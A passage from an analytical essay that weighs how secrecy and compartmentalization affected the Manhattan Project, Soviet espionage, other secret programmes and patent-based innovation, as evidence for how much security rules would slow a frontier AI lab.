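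Groves did not believe Condon's explanation and suggested in his memoir that Condon really left because he expected the project to fail and did not want his name attached to it. Both explanations could be true, and there is no way to tell how much Condon would have contributed if he had stayed. His resignation does show that strict secrecy can drive away a senior scientist almost immediately, and it came when the project desperately needed people like him.

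Oppenheimer won much of what Condon had wanted inside the laboratory. Scientists could discuss the whole problem with each other, while the fence, censorship and travel rules kept the discussion from spreading. Groves accepted the arrangement reluctantly and particularly disliked the weekly colloquium, where scientists from every division heard what the others were doing. John Manley, one of Oppenheimer's principal assistants, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Manley's Interview (1965)* that about 400 people attended these evening meetings. Someone would report on a group's progress for an hour, and questions and ideas might take another hour. The division leaders and a few consultants made policy decisions in smaller meetings.

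The laboratory needed its flexibility in the summer of 1944. Its planned plutonium bomb would have fired one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors released so many stray neutrons that such a bomb would fizzle before the pieces had come together. Within about a month, Oppenheimer had reorganized the laboratory around implosion, a method of squeezing plutonium with explosives. The reorganization brought together nuclear physicists, explosives experts and mathematicians, and most of the scientists already knew the problem they were being moved to. The same change could plausibly have taken months at a laboratory with separate compartments and cooling-off periods, though there is no way to test this.

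#### The computing group

Feynman's lecture describes the closest thing to such an experiment. The Army had sent Los Alamos a group of soldiers, many just out of high school, to calculate the behaviour of implosion bombs on punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months.

When Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the project to the soldiers in it. They became excited, worked nights without supervision and invented better ways to run the machines. They finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate.

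Secrecy can't account for all of that. The group had a new leader and more practice, and it had learned to run several problems through the machines at once. But some of the improvements came from the soldiers themselves, who could hardly have improved a calculation without knowing its purpose. Even if understanding the work only doubled their speed, that would be a much larger effect than the 10% slowdown Aschenbrenner assumed for a locked-down AI lab. However, this was one small group that had been told nothing about the purpose of its work, and most AI researchers would at least know that they were training a model.

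#### Getting round the rules

Scientists outside Los Alamos had less freedom, but they did not always obey the rules. Szilard himself said that compartmentalization was not very successful because important matters gradually leaked through. In Chicago he had no fixed task, and Hilberry recalled that the laboratory used him as "a communication device". He wandered between groups and told each one what he was thinking, and from this they also learned what everyone else was doing.

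Violations by scientists like Szilard meant that the wartime policy slowed research less than its written rules would suggest. Groves's investigators followed Szilard for years and found nothing. Similar rules could slow a modern lab more, because access controls and monitoring software would catch someone like him much sooner.

### How long were the delays?

The table lists the delay to each decision or piece of work separately from any resulting delay to the bomb, which was usually shorter or is unknown.

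| Episode | Time lost | Effect on the bomb's date | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urey could not discuss U-235 with Szilard and Fermi, 1940–41 | Up to 14 months; Szilard said 18 | Unknown | The order rests on Szilard's word, and its effect is conjecture |
| Briggs dissolved the committee of recent immigrants, 1940 | Four and a half to six months | Unknown | Szilard's first-hand account; the motive was mainly political |
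| Briggs kept British papers in his safe, 1941 | A few months at most | Unknown, probably small | Oliphant's first-hand account |
| The Army took up thermal diffusion late, 1943–44 | About 17 months | Probably some weeks, for the uranium bomb only | The dates are well documented; compartments were one cause among several |
| Oak Ridge staff did not know about the effect of water | No known delay | None known | Feynman's recollection |
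| The computing group did not know what it was calculating | Most of nine months' work | Unknown | Feynman's recollection, with other changes at the same time |

The first three rows overlap, so adding them would count some months twice. Even if compartments caused the full 14 months of delay, they would have lengthened the project from 43 months to 57, counting from October 1940, a slowdown of about 25%. The documented cases after 1942 add up to a few weeks out of nearly three years, or perhaps 2 or 3%.

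Neither figure is a good estimate for a compartmentalized AI lab. The first is right only if one missed conversation held up the entire national programme. The second leaves out questions that nobody remembered because nobody had asked them. The physicist James Franck accepted after the war that the Army had needed to be strict, but he still thought the policy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time, though he didn't say how much.

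Los Alamos was the group most like a frontier AI lab, and it was also the one Groves compartmentalized least. It shows that several hundred researchers can do difficult work quickly at a fenced site while talking freely to one another, though Soviet spies worked there too. It is poor evidence that they could have worked as quickly if they had been compartmentalized from one another.

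## Did compartmentalization keep the bomb's secrets?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Its designers had copied the American plutonium bomb, using information from spies at Los Alamos. Groves's compartments limited what most of the project's workers could have given away. They did much less to stop the most damaging spies, whose jobs required them to know many of the secrets they stole.

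*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that about 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian projects. Only a few hundred of them could have told the Soviet Union anything of sweeping importance. The staff attributed this partly to compartmentalization, but noted that most workers lacked the scientific training to understand the main secrets and so would have been of little use to Moscow under any rules. Soviet intelligence mostly ignored such people and concentrated on insiders.

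### What the spies could see

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and Communist, did the most damage. He came to the United States with a British team, and American officials accepted Britain's word that he was loyal. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, the method the K-25 plant used to enrich uranium, and he could see every part of that research. In August 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Its head, Hans Bethe, later said that Fuchs "knew everything we did".

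Stricter compartments would have kept some of this from Fuchs. Oppenheimer wrote that the British team could see all the laboratory's information and reports, even on work it took no part in. Fuchs could therefore read about the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon then at an early stage, and he attended a conference on it in 1946, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). But he worked on implosion himself, so no need-to-know rule could have kept it from him. He also kept his knowledge of gaseous diffusion when he left New York. People could carry knowledge between projects in the same way even under RAND's level 5, which lets them move between top compartments.

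Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he decided to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He worked on experiments that tested implosion. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Hall gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb and of ways to purify plutonium. Compartments would probably have kept the purification methods from him, since other people worked on those. He might also have learned less about the complete bomb, but he would still have known that the laboratory was trying implosion.

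David Greenglass was an Army machinist who made moulds for the explosive charges that squeezed the plutonium. He learned he was working on an atomic bomb only when his wife told him, after she heard it from the Soviet network that wanted to recruit him. He then learned far more than his job required and drew a diagram of the bomb for a courier. Compartments might have stopped most of this, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked him as the least useful of the four spies it studied. He couldn't supply a formula describing the explosive charges when a Soviet official asked for one. He was probably most useful for confirming what Fuchs reported.

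George Koval, whom Soviet military intelligence had recruited before the war, was a radiation safety officer at the production sites in Oak Ridge and later Dayton, Ohio. Workers at Dayton prepared polonium for the initiator, the part of the bomb that supplies neutrons to start the chain reaction. Ord lists details of the initiator among the information Koval passed on. Compartments are a weak defence against someone in Koval's job, because a safety officer has to enter places where other staff may not go. The project could have divided the rounds among several officers, but then none of them could have checked a whole plant, as Segrè had to.

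This list may still be incomplete, since historians identified another Los Alamos spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

Some important secrets reached the Soviets through Britain, outside any American compartment. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviets the conclusions of the MAUD report, the British study that had found a bomb to be possible. The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project that Soviet intelligence failed for several years to reach the people Moscow had named in the United States. For a couple of years its chief source on the Manhattan Project was Britain, which exchanged information with the Americans. Groves's compartmentalization of his own laboratories could not protect information that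 the British also had.

Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that the Manhattan Project's security force did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos, although it tapped telephones and read mail. Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, was known for obeying the security rules scrupulously, while Szilard, who constantly broke them, was not a spy. Investigators who look for people who talk too freely may therefore investigate the wrong people.

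### How much time did espionage save?

Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviets, made soon after Fuchs's arrest in 1950, mostly fall between one and two years. Groves and Oppenheimer each thought Fuchs might have saved them about a year. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee's staff put the combined effect of Fuchs, Greenglass and two physicists from the Canadian project at 18 months or more, though they had no proof that one of the physicists, Bruno Pontecorvo, had spied before he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950.

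Historians with better access to Soviet records have reached similar figures. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, believes that stolen secrets saved it months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Ord gives one to two years as the usual range for all the spies. If Ord's range is right, the American lead would have been 61 to 73 months without espionage, and the spies cut it by 20 to 33%.

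Washington's surprise at the Soviet test in 1949 is poor evidence that espionage greatly sped up the Soviet bomb. Houghton notes that American experts had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, so many people looked to espionage for an explanation. But Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had originally promised a bomb by 1947, so the test came about two years later than he had promised.

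Much of the delay came from a shortage of uranium rather than a lack of secret information, and an earlier bomb design would have been little help without material to put in it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. A Soviet team had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Groves thought Fuchs had also saved the Soviets a year. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

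Stolen information also did not replace industrial experience. Fuchs had described gaseous diffusion in detail, yet Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The first Soviet plutonium reactor had to shut down for a year.

Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, suspected that the MAUD report was a trap, and with German troops approaching Moscow, nobody acted on it. Kurchatov did not see it until about a year later. The Soviets' own compartments probably reduced the value of what they stole. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from, so they had to repeat the work. Some thought another Soviet group had supplied the answers, and others admired his intuition. Wellerstein considers the time saved hard to quantify because the scientists repeated the work and because making the nuclear material was most of the job.

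The hydrogen bomb provides a rough test of how much a stolen design helps. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American design, which American designers later abandoned too. Soviet officials set up two groups to study the problem and showed his information to only one. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist in the other group, came up with a different design, which the Soviets tested first, in 1953. The comparison isn't clean, because the groups had different people and ideas, but the stolen design clearly gave its recipients no decisive advantage.

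Other leaks did save real work. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium was mixed evenly with the material that slows neutrons, and had concluded that such a reactor needed enriched uranium, which they couldn't make. In 1943, Ord writes, they learned from espionage that the British and Americans were building reactors with natural uranium, and almost immediately worked out how to arrange it in separate lumps. They also learned that these reactors would make plutonium for a bomb. The historian Richard Rhodes's estimate of two years rests mainly on that discovery. Fuchs later told them about plutonium's stray neutrons, which ruled out the gun design. Each of these facts fits in a sentence, and many people in any reactor or weapons laboratory would need to know it.

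### Germany, Japan and the public

The project stayed largely hidden from Germany, Japan and the American public. Compartmentalization was plainly one reason the public didn't know, because a large share of the workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb and so could not have told their families.

Germany's failure to learn the bomb's secrets is harder to credit to compartmentalization. Ord finds little sign that German or Japanese spies accomplished much. The Soviets could recruit Communists who wanted to help a wartime ally, whereas many of the project's leading scientists had fled the Nazis and were unlikely to help Germany. We therefore don't know how well compartmentalization would have protected the secrets against a determined German effort.

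A stolen design might not have helped Germany much. Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that Germany's nuclear scientists were poorly coordinated and had very little official support. Holloway recounts that in 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources he needed for a bomb. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists weren't serious. Heisenberg was a prisoner in England when he heard about Hiroshima on the radio, and at first he doubted that it was an atomic bomb.

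One secret that might have changed this was that the Americans believed a bomb was feasible and were spending enormous sums on it. Ord considers feasibility among the project's most important secrets, because governments were reluctant to commit so much money to something that might fail. Compartments helped protect it by keeping thousands of workers from knowing what the factories were for. But hiding the project's existence also took a lot of effort, and the Joint Committee's staff thought this had left security officers with too little time to screen the few hundred people who could do the most harm.

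### What secrecy gave away

Suddenly ceasing to publish can also reveal a secret. According to a review of Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from American journals. He guessed that the physicists who wrote them were now working on a bomb, and in 1942 he urged Stalin to start a project. Ord dates the Soviet discovery to 1940. The clue's effect is uncertain, because Moscow already had the MAUD report, and Holloway links Stalin's order of September 1942 to intelligence about German work. Still, the scientists who stopped publishing to keep Germany ignorant had unintentionally revealed their work to Flyorov. An AI lab that stops publishing on one promising method runs a similar risk, though the risk is smaller if the lab publishes little about any of its methods.

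After Hiroshima, the US government deliberately released a good deal of information about the bomb. Groves knew his scientists would soon return to universities and start talking. He commissioned Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write an official account of what they could discuss, so that anyone who went further could face prosecution. The Smyth Report appeared on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described uranium enrichment, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion.

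Ord thinks the report would have greatly helped most countries but mainly confirmed what the Soviets had already learned from their spies. The exception was a sentence in the first version about reactor poisoning, in which waste products build up and suppress the chain reaction. Officials removed it from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the missing sentence and realized that it mattered.

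### What open discussion cost Los Alamos

Open discussion at Los Alamos, including the weekly colloquium, helped its scientists solve problems but also gave the spies more to report. Compartments increase a laboratory's lead only if they delay the rival more than they delay the laboratory. Suppose espionage saved the Soviets 18 months, and a third of that depended on the free exchange of information within Los Alamos. Compartments that eliminated that third would have delayed the Soviet bomb by six months. If they had also delayed the American bomb by six months, the lead would have stayed at 49 months.

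The figure of one third is a guess and may well be too high. The Soviets learned about plutonium before Los Alamos opened in April 1943, Fuchs learned about gaseous diffusion in New York, and he worked on implosion himself. Open discussion mainly added details of other people's work, confirmation from people like Greenglass, and early ideas about the hydrogen bomb. Nobody knows how long strict compartments would have delayed the laboratory either, although they would have been especially harmful during the 1944 reorganization around implosion.

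The race was also unusual because Stalin made the bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima. If the Americans had finished later, he might have started his crash programme later too, so a slower Los Alamos might have lost less of its lead than this calculation suggests. It would still have missed its most important deadline, the end of the war.

More narrowly, Groves could have let the British team see only the work it was helping with, or insisted on investigating its members himself. British officials had known since 1941 that German police reports named Fuchs as a Communist, though they couldn't check the claim. Turning him away would have prevented more damage than any rule about who could attend the colloquium. But it would also have slowed the laboratory, because Bethe considered him one of the most valuable people in the division.

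## What do other secret research programmes show?

Los Alamos kept outsiders away with a fence but let its scientists talk freely inside it. Lockheed's Skunk Works and British wartime radar research, two secret programmes known for their speed, worked in much the same way. In three less successful programmes, secrecy may have kept knowledge from people who could have used it, but each also had other problems.

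### Lockheed's Skunk Works

The Skunk Works is the aircraft maker Lockheed's workshop for secret projects. Kelly Johnson founded it in 1943 with a small team that designed and built the prototype of an early American jet fighter in 143 days. The workshop's U-2 spy plane first flew in August 1955, about eight months after President Eisenhower approved it.

Johnson's rules told managers to use between a tenth and a quarter of the people an ordinary project would have, and to strictly control outsiders' access. Designers worked close to the shop floor, so a machinist who couldn't make a part could ask the engineer who had drawn it. A team that small hardly needs compartments, and the same is true of Safe Superintelligence. But Johnson also had excellent engineers, little paperwork and customers who decided quickly, and any of these could have mattered more than open conversation.

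Security became much stricter in the late 1970s, when the workshop was building stealth aircraft, which reflect very little radar. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, insisted that stealth programmes qualified for the strictest classification, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Under this "special access" classification, even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval for each programme.

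Ben Rich, who succeeded Johnson, complained about the security rules in his memoir, *Skunk Works*. Nobody could be alone in a room with a blueprint, so if one of two machinists went to the toilet, the other had to lock the blueprint away until he came back. Rich thought classification could add up to 25% to a manufacturer's costs, but this is an executive's estimate and covers only money, not the time the rules wasted. His team still flew the first F-117 stealth fighter 31 months after starting full development.

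The F-117 also depended on openly published research. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how waves scatter from edges. Denys Overholser, a Lockheed mathematician, read a translation in the 1970s and used it to work out how much radar an aircraft made of flat panels would reflect. A closed team can learn from outside research without sharing its own, but only while other people keep publishing.

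### Britain's Sunday Soviets

The Telecommunications Research Establishment developed radar for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War. Its head, A. P. Rowe, held meetings in his office on Sundays, when senior officers could get away from London. People called them "Sunday Soviets" because rank counted for little. A junior scientist could tell an air marshal that his idea wouldn't work, and officers could describe what was going wrong in combat.

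At one of these meetings in October 1941, the group discussed why bombers couldn't find their targets at night. Within about a week, scientists had flown a short-wave radar set over southern England and seen that towns stood out clearly from the countryside. This work led to H2S, a radar that bombers first used in January 1943.

Rowe's Sunday meetings plausibly saved time, because the officers knew the problem and the scientists had equipment that might solve it. But radar also had top priority and many of Britain's best physicists, and nobody can say how fast they would have worked without the meetings. Secrecy also deprived the radar programme of Frisch and Peierls.

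Germany recovered an H2S radar set from a bomber shot down near Rotterdam, days after the radar was first used. Restricting attendance at the meetings could not have prevented this.

### The A-12 Avenger II

The Skunk Works could share what it knew about stealth among its own staff. The A-12 Avenger II, a stealth attack aircraft for the US Navy's carriers, raises the question of whether that knowledge reached the next programme. In January 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a fixed-price contract worth up to $4.8 billion to develop the aircraft. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years behind schedule and spending $120 million to $150 million a month, according to the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion on the case (reproduced by FindLaw). The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991, after the companies had spent $3.88 billion without delivering an aircraft.

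They sued, arguing that the government had withheld vital knowledge about designing and making stealth aircraft. The government had gained that knowledge from the F-117 and Northrop's B-2 bomber, both special access programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *Led to Sticker Shock* reported in 1989 that the B-2 was so secret that many small subcontractors didn't know which aircraft their parts were for.

John Lehman, who was Navy secretary when the A-12 programme began, gave some support to the companies' account. In a 1995 deposition quoted in a forum discussion, *A-12 Avenger Scenario(s)*, he said there had been an "unquestioned assumption" that the Navy would have full access to B-2 technology. If Lehman was right, the Navy started the programme expecting help that the aircraft's builders say they never received.

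The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* gives a good reply. The companies had not made their bid conditional on access to other secret programmes. They had assured the Navy that they and their subcontractors, including Lockheed, had real experience of stealth, and they had bid 7.5% below their own cost estimate. Before the award, the Navy warned them that their design would weigh thousands of pounds more than they claimed, and less than six months after signing they found that the Navy was right. When they asked to renegotiate in June 1990, they blamed the fixed-price contract and didn't mention a lack of knowledge.

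The brief argues one side's case, and overweight aircraft and optimistic bids are common even without secrecy. Competition may also have mattered, because Northrop had led the losing team and had little reason to help the winners.

Secrecy then prevented anyone from settling the question. The government let ten members of the companies' legal team see some B-2 and F-117 secrets, but witnesses revealed others that neither side's lawyers were allowed to know, and the trial court stopped the inquiry. The court later said nobody could know whether the withheld information would have helped either side. In 2011, twenty years after the cancellation, the Supreme Court left each side with the money it already had.

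### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Compartments may do more harm when they divide a single programme. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme at enormous expense. She argues that hiding the programme raised costs and made the science worse.

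Much of the necessary knowledge was tacit, meaning people learned it through practice and could not fully write it down. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of Vector, an institute founded in the 1970s. Its staff included leading virologists, but they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from scientists at another secret institute. She thinks they would have taken much longer without that training.

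Soviet officials nevertheless avoided direct links between institutes, to limit what any one person knew. This made it harder to turn laboratory results into large-scale production, since researchers and production staff needed to solve problems together. Advances at the better institutes also failed to spread to the others. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in her reply to reviewers (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*) that the programme's last 20 years produced no weapons based on genetically engineered microbes, though these had been a main goal.

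Ken Alibek, who worked inside the programme, gives the opposite verdict in his memoir *Biohazard*. He writes that it succeeded beyond anything the Kremlin had dared to hope, and points to stockpiles that included hundreds of tons of anthrax. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Alibek was impressed by how much the programme produced, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked whether it invented new weapons. Compartments might do little harm to the mass production of something people already know how to make, as at Groves's factories, but much more harm to research.

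It is still hard to say how much of the failure was due to secrecy. The Soviets started 20 years before the Americans but had achieved only about as much by the 1960s, so their programme was already inefficient before the treaty. Its scientists also faced political interference, shortages and punishment for failure, which encouraged some of them to fake results. The American programme, which was legal at the time, disappointed the US military too.

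One of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, asks how such a badly organized programme achieved anything. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may even have helped, by giving scientists places to hide from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the party and secret police had representatives at every site, and she warns against explaining success or failure by any single cause. Her interviews are good evidence that isolation caused problems, but they aren't enough to separate the resulting slowdown from the effects of other factors.

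### Secret cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, discovered public-key cryptography several years before anyone outside the agency. Public-key cryptography lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it.

James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, showed in January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. It required a mathematical operation that was easy to do but very hard for an outsider to reverse, and his colleagues failed to find one for nearly four years. In late 1973, someone described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist who had joined only weeks earlier. Cocks solved it in about half an hour by multiplying two large prime numbers, since it is hard to work out the primes from their product.

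Outside researchers moved faster once they had the idea. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it in November 1976, and by April 1977 three researchers at MIT had found essentially the same solution as Cocks. That took about five months, or somewhat longer counting from when drafts began to circulate. One pair of cases can't establish how much faster open research is, and luck clearly played a part. But Cocks needed so little time that GCHQ might well have had the answer years earlier if more number theorists had known about the problem.

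GCHQ's secrecy preserved a lead of about 41 months over the MIT team, but the agency made no practical use of its discovery. Secrecy is only one possible reason, because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time and a government could send keys by courier. GCHQ didn't reveal the discovery until 1997, by which time the public version was helping to secure payments on the internet. A frontier lab would probably use a valuable insight in its next model, so it is less likely to leave a discovery unused.

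### The 1970 task force

The Pentagon's own advisers concluded that it kept far too much research secret (Defense Science Board, 1970). The physicist Frederick Seitz led the board's Task Force on Secrecy, which reached this conclusion. Its members included Edward Teller, a leading figure in the development of the hydrogen bomb, so the task force was not hostile to weapons research.

The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. It advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for vital information, because rivals would steal it or work it out themselves. The task force offered no data for either number.

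A year of secrecy is short for a weapon that will remain in service for decades, but it might protect an AI lab's insight for most of its useful life. By Amodei's estimate, American AI companies seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than a year. The task force added that any lead gained through secrecy would be temporary unless further advances followed, so a lab that slowed its own research too much would eventually have little left to protect.

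Its members thought officials paid too little attention to this slowdown. Secret laboratories were finding it harder to recruit the most brilliant people, and their staff worked in growing isolation, with little scrutiny from other scientists. One member predicted that if this continued for another decade, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre. The Vietnam War was also putting many scientists off military work, so secrecy wasn't the only cause. The prediction also looks too gloomy, since Lockheed flew its first stealth prototype seven years later.

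The task force was especially critical of special access, which it thought would more likely than not seriously impede difficult technical programmes. It examined one laser programme, Eighth Card, and decided that special access should never have applied to it. It also argued that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government released wartime research in 1946. That may be true, but both fields were growing quickly anyway, and nobody knows what would have happened if the research had stayed secret.

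Its main recommendation was to leave research and most early development open and to concentrate secrecy on detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. This might reduce the amount of classified technical information by as much as 90%. An AI lab would find it hard to separate the two, because a successful experiment can go into the next training run with little further development.

### Why the famous cases mislead

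Little-known secret projects are better evidence than famous ones of how much secrecy usually delays work. Suppose a government runs 50 secret projects, of which five succeed brilliantly, five end in scandal, and 40 finish a few months late because of secrecy. Historians will mostly write about the first ten. The A-12's troubles, for example, are well known largely because its builders went to court.

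Fast secret projects also tend to have money, priority and carefully chosen staff. If these advantages double a team's speed and secrecy then slows it by 20%, the team still works 60% faster than an ordinary one, so an observer could easily conclude that secrecy helped. Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996), in *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, tested the popular claim that secret programmes buy weapons more efficiently. They doubted that many other programmes could fully reproduce the F-117's special circumstances.

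| Programme | Main restriction | Result | Evidence that the restriction affected speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk Works | Few people allowed in | Very fast development | Weak; staff, money and quick decisions could explain it |
| British radar | Outsiders excluded, but free discussion inside | Fast development | Fair for the effect of one meeting, weak overall |
| A-12 | Limited access to other stealth programmes | Cancelled after three years | Disputed, and impossible to test in court |
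| Soviet biological weapons | Few links between institutes | Large stockpiles, little success with engineered microbes | Fair that it did harm, none on how much |
| GCHQ cryptography | Few people knew of the problem | Nearly four years to a solution, then no use | Fair for the slow solution, weak for the lack of use |

In both fast programmes, staff could discuss their work with the colleagues they needed. That alone can't make a programme fast, because the A-12's builders could presumably talk to each other too. If their complaint was justified, the people who knew the most about stealth were in other programmes.

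The 1970 task force similarly argued that special access could work during the Second World War because most of the best scientists and engineers were already doing secret research full time. By 1970, most of the best worked outside secret programmes. Frontier labs are closer to the wartime situation because they employ many of the field's leading researchers, but a lab that separates those researchers from one another loses much of that advantage.

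## How much does secrecy slow people who build on earlier inventions?

Patent records cover thousands of ordinary inventions, so they avoid one problem with famous secret projects, which historians pick out for their success or failure. The records also let economists measure follow-on innovation, meaning new work that builds on an earlier invention. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works, and later patents cite the most closely related earlier ones. If secrecy leads people to build less on an invention, its patent should receive fewer citations.

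Comparing secret inventions with open ones is misleading, because governments tend to hide the inventions they think matter most. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which a rule change hides or reveals some inventions but not other, similar ones. Suppose patents in each of two fields average ten citations. After a new secrecy rule covers one field, its average falls to nine, while the other field's rises to twelve. Without the rule, the first field's average would probably have risen to twelve too. If so, the rule reduced citations by three per patent, not one.

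### Secret patents in the Second World War

The largest such experiment began in July 1940, when Congress let the US patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) puts the wartime total at about 11,200 orders, or roughly one application in 25. In the peak years, the orders covered 61% of patents filed in radar and 71% in cryptography. An inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent and go to prison for two years, and had no right of appeal.

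Any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree to release it, so most secrecy orders stayed in force until the war ended. The patent office lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

Because of this mass release, secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent if the inventor had applied in 1940, but almost nothing if they had applied in 1945. Gross compared secret patents with open ones from the same technical class and year, then used this difference in delay to check whether secret patents did worse the longer they were hidden. His records covered 8,475 secrecy orders, 6,353 of which were on applications that had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which the mass release did not cover.

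Across all patents, Gross found no clear effect on whether they were later cited. But among patents from firms and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were 13 or 14 percentage points more likely to ever be cited than those from 1940, relative to comparable open patents. The margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 22 points for the 13-point estimate. The difference was clearest in whether a patent received at least one or two citations. Gross could not detect it at higher counts, so his results don't show that secrecy held back the inventions that later became most influential.

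Several checks suggest that secrecy caused the difference. Patents that officials considered hiding but left open showed no such pattern. Firms' citations to their own patents didn't show it either, as one would expect if their engineers still knew about the hidden inventions. The share of reviewed patents that officials made secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945. This suggests that officials became less choosy, so the result probably doesn't come from their hiding only the most important inventions by 1945.

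Firms with wartime research contracts suffered no detectable loss from secrecy. They could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. This is encouraging for a lab that plans to pass summaries between compartments, but the contractors also had the government as a customer, which may have mattered more than the ability to share inventions.

The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Patents filed after that cited long-hidden inventions about as often as briefly hidden ones. Gross calls this a lost generation of follow-on innovation. Inventors took up the ideas once they could see them, but some years late. Many AI insights would be obsolete after such a delay.

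#### What the firms did next

Secrecy orders also drove some firms out of fields they had worked in. Gross compared how likely firms were to patent in a field before and after the war, based on how many of their wartime applications in that field had become secret. The table shows the estimated change in percentage points for a firm whose applications had all become secret, relative to a firm with almost no secret applications.

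| Type of firm | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Wartime research contract | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more pre-war patents | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Gross thinks these firms cut or redirected their research, because the small firms changed most and large firms would have been more likely to switch from patents to trade secrets. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, and the firms may have kept inventing without patenting. Researchers at a compartmentalized lab might also redirect their work, avoiding problems that would put them in a compartment.

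The firms also lost sales, which wouldn't necessarily happen to a compartmentalized lab. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical maker, for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. A firm that can't sell an invention has less reason to improve it, so some of the lost innovation may have been due to lost sales rather than lack of access to knowledge.

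#### Did the orders keep the secrets?

Gross also tested whether the secrecy orders worked. He tracked about 1,100 new words from wartime patent titles in books scanned by Google. Words from secret patents, which Gross says included "radar" and "penicillin", followed the same trend as other new words until 1945, then became more common and stayed so. The orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, although other wartime security rules covered much of the same work.

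But published books can't show what spies learned. This test would have missed Klaus Fuchs's reports to Moscow, for example, so it is better evidence about publication than about espionage.

### How large is the loss?

Gross compared long and short periods of secrecy during wartime. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) compares secrecy with ordinary publication in peacetime. It uses secrecy orders issued under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 on patents filed between 1982 and 2000.

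Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the researchers counted citations to the older patents it built on. Suppose patent A describes a radar antenna and patent B improves it. If B becomes secret, other inventors can still cite A. But if B would have drawn more people into that line of work, keeping it secret should also reduce citations to A.

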